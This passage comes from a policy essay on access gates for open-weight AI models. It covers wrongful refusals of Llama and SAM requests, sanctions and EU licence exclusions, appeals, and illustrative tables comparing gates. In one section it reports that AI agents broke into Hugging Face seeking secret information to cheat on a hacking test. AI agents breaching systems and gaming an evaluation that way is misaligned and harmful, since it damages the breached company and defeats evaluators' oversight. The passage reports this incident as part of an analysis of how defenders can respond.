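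Independent users also report refusals. In *Access request rejected for meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, hugepofs, a self-taught hobbyist in Arkansas, reports being refused after giving "Independent Developer" as an affiliation. *Systematic rejection for Llama models access* is by a self-taught student in France who needed Llama for online courses. Meta refused all of the student's requests, one in under 30 seconds, which the student took as proof that no person had read it. The student asked whether Meta required an institutional affiliation, since the licence doesn't mention one. The lack of an affiliation can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also refused people at universities.

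These posts are weak evidence of how often wrongful refusals happen. Nobody has verified what the applicants say, people who get approved have no reason to post, and someone planning to misuse the weights would say much the same thing. But the number and variety of the complaints make it hard to believe that all of them came from people Meta had good reason to stop.

The refusal did the French student little harm, because Qwen 8B, an open download, was good enough for the course. A refusal does more harm when there is no substitute. A computer science professor in Cameroon told Ibrahim and colleagues that he had to change a master's student's topic because they couldn't get a dataset. A researcher who is refused the only model of its kind could also have to change topic.

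### Excluded countries

Meta's one public explanation for refusals is in *Access request FAQ*, where samuelselvan posted on behalf of Meta's Llama team that Llama 3 is available everywhere "except in comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions". The FAQ gives the same sentence as the answer to why Meta rejects requests and why people in China and Russia can't get the model. But the United States has no such blanket sanctions on China, and the explanation doesn't fit applicants in France or Arkansas at all.

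GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) explains that American sanctions generally forbid companies from doing business with anyone in certain countries, but that how they apply to digital services is uncertain. Some companies respond by blocking everyone there, including developers who have done nothing wrong.

Applicants from other countries suspect that Meta treats them the same way. ddonetskov's thread *Access Request* includes a complaint from someone in Kazakhstan, but also one from a student researcher in Wisconsin. Meta also rejected requests for SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images, from an undergraduate at Xidian University in China (Issea-Occupia, in *Request for Reconsideration / Reset of Rejected SAM 3.1 Access*) and an engineer at a Shanghai robotics company (CUDDLIU, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*).

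One applicant counted 20 Chinese names and four Slavic ones among the 28 refused people in a thread (*Does the repo's admin discriminate against Chinese people?*). Telling whether that is discrimination requires knowing how many people with such names applied and how many got in.

Refusing applicants from a particular country mostly affects those who tell the truth about where they are. In a Hugging Face thread that HLearning started about refusals of Chinese accounts, one person advised the others to delete their requests and reapply with a different country. Others couldn't find a way to delete theirs, but another commenter offered copies from his own repositories.

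Something similar happened with hosted access. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*) looked for words typical of ChatGPT in scientific writing and found more of them in papers from countries where OpenAI restricts the service. That comparison can't show that the restrictions increased use, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

Some licences openly exclude regions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 don't let people or companies based in the EU use the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Someone who lives in the EU may still use these models at work if their employer is based elsewhere, but not for a project of their own. The rule applies whatever the person intends to do with the model. It may explain why Meta refused Llama 3.2 to an applicant in France whom it had approved for Llama 3 and 3.1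 (FalconNet, in *France => Access request rejected*), but not why it refused those two earlier models to the French student. Tencent's licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 has a broader exclusion and doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025).

### Blank fields and people who never apply

Some applicants think they were refused because they left part of the form incomplete. A student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem thought Meta had refused him because he left the affiliation field blank (AdirTuval, in *Got rejected because I didn't fill the Affiliation field*). zrcml123, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, suspected that the cause was an incomplete consent to share contact details, and offered to agree to it. Both were willing to provide what was missing, but a reviewer who sees only the incomplete form can't distinguish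 them from someone who is hiding something.

Most people who are unwilling to give a legal name and date of birth never apply, so they don't appear in any list of refusals. They may include a journalist investigating the developer, or an employee whose company doesn't want a competitor to know what it is working on. Some people who would misuse the weights also leave when asked for these details.

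No developer appears to have published its approval rate. Meta has announced how many people requested Llama, but not how many it approved. A developer could easily work out the rate from Hugging Face's access report, but the rate alone wouldn't show how many refusals were mistaken. To estimate that, a developer could thoroughly check a random sample of the people it refused.

### A defender with the weights in hand

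In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents were running on OpenAI's models and looking for secret information that would let them cheat on a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face didn't know this when it began to investigate. It wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first sent the log to leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the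 company.

The refusals in this case came from safeguards on hosted services, not from a download gate, and anyone could download GLM-5.2. The case shows that a defender may depend on having the weights, but it is not evidence that gates have harmed defenders. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Hugging Face's experience does suggest how a badly designed gate could harm defenders. If the only suitable model had required a review lasting several days, Hugging Face would have lost the time it saved. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model before an incident, which would mostly solve this problem, because a team that already has an approved copy can analyse whatever it likes without asking the developer again. But a small company may not think of applying until somebody attacks it, and it may not have the hardware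 to run the model.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument in a letter that July. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes them as saying that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The companies opposed a ban on open weights, and a gate that approved defenders quickly would meet much of their concern.

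### A lenient gate and a strict one

The table uses the same 10,000 applicants. The lenient gate refuses only forms that look obviously wrong, which stops 1% of harmless applicants and 5% of misusers. The strict gate requires an institutional affiliation. In the last column, half of those refused by the strict gate appeal, and the developer accepts 80% of the harmless applicants who appeal and 40% of the misusers who do. All of these rates are illustrative.

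| | Lenient gate | Strict gate | Strict gate with appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless applicants refused, out of 9,900 | 99 | 2,970 | 1,782 |
| Misusers refused, out of 100 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| Harmless applicants refused for each misuser refused | 20 | 59 | 45 |

The strict gate stops 45 more misusers than the lenient one, but it also stops 2,871 more harmless people, about 64 for each additional misuser. That may be a good trade for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it is a bad one for an ordinary chatbot.

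People who disagree about gates would also disagree about how many of those refused go without the capability. If four-fifths of the additional misusers refused by the strict gate find another route, but only half of the additional harmless people do, the strict gate screens out nine more misusers and about 1,436 more harmless people, or 160 for each misuser. Someone who thinks gates stop only casual users expects nearly every serious misuser to find another route, so they would see the strict gate as doing harm with almost no benefit. Someone who thinks gates delay misuse also has to consider whether misusers or defenders wait longer, and in Commey's baseline defenders do.

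Wrongful refusals are a problem for the view that gates signal norms of careful release. People in ddonetskov's thread mocked Llama as "invite only open source" and accused Meta of racism. People learn little about careful release from a gate that seems arbitrary, and they may become more willing to share copies with those who were refused.

### Appeals, fast reviews and trusted defenders

Developers can reduce wrongful refusals, but each way of doing so gives up some screening.

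An appeal would help people who left a field blank. On Hugging Face, the author can set a rejected request back to pending and can give a reason of up to 200 characters. Meta invites people whose intended use its licence forbids or leaves unclear to email it, and considers their cases individually, but several people it refused found no way to appeal. Appeals also give liars a second attempt. If a reviewer catches 90% of false applications and judges the appeal independently, a liar who appeals has a 19% chance of getting in instead of 10%. Giving reasons probably raises that chance further, because the liar learns which answer to change.

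A faster review helps defenders in the middle of an incident and students with a deadline. But some casual misusers give up because they have to wait, and a developer that answers within minutes no longer deters them. If it speeds up without hiring more reviewers, they also have less time to look up each applicant. The accuracy of an instant automatic decision depends on its rules, as the refusal in under 30 seconds suggests.

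A developer can also approve trusted defenders before they need the model. Hugging Face lets developers grant access to people who haven't asked for it, but only as individuals, so each member of a security team who downloads the weights would need approval. Like downloads for credentialed researchers, this works best for people at recognised organisations. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software alone may be just as important a defender, but looks much like the hobbyist in Arkansas on a form. Admitting such volunteers based on their published work gives the developer more to check, and an attacker with a respectable public project could get in the same way. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely.
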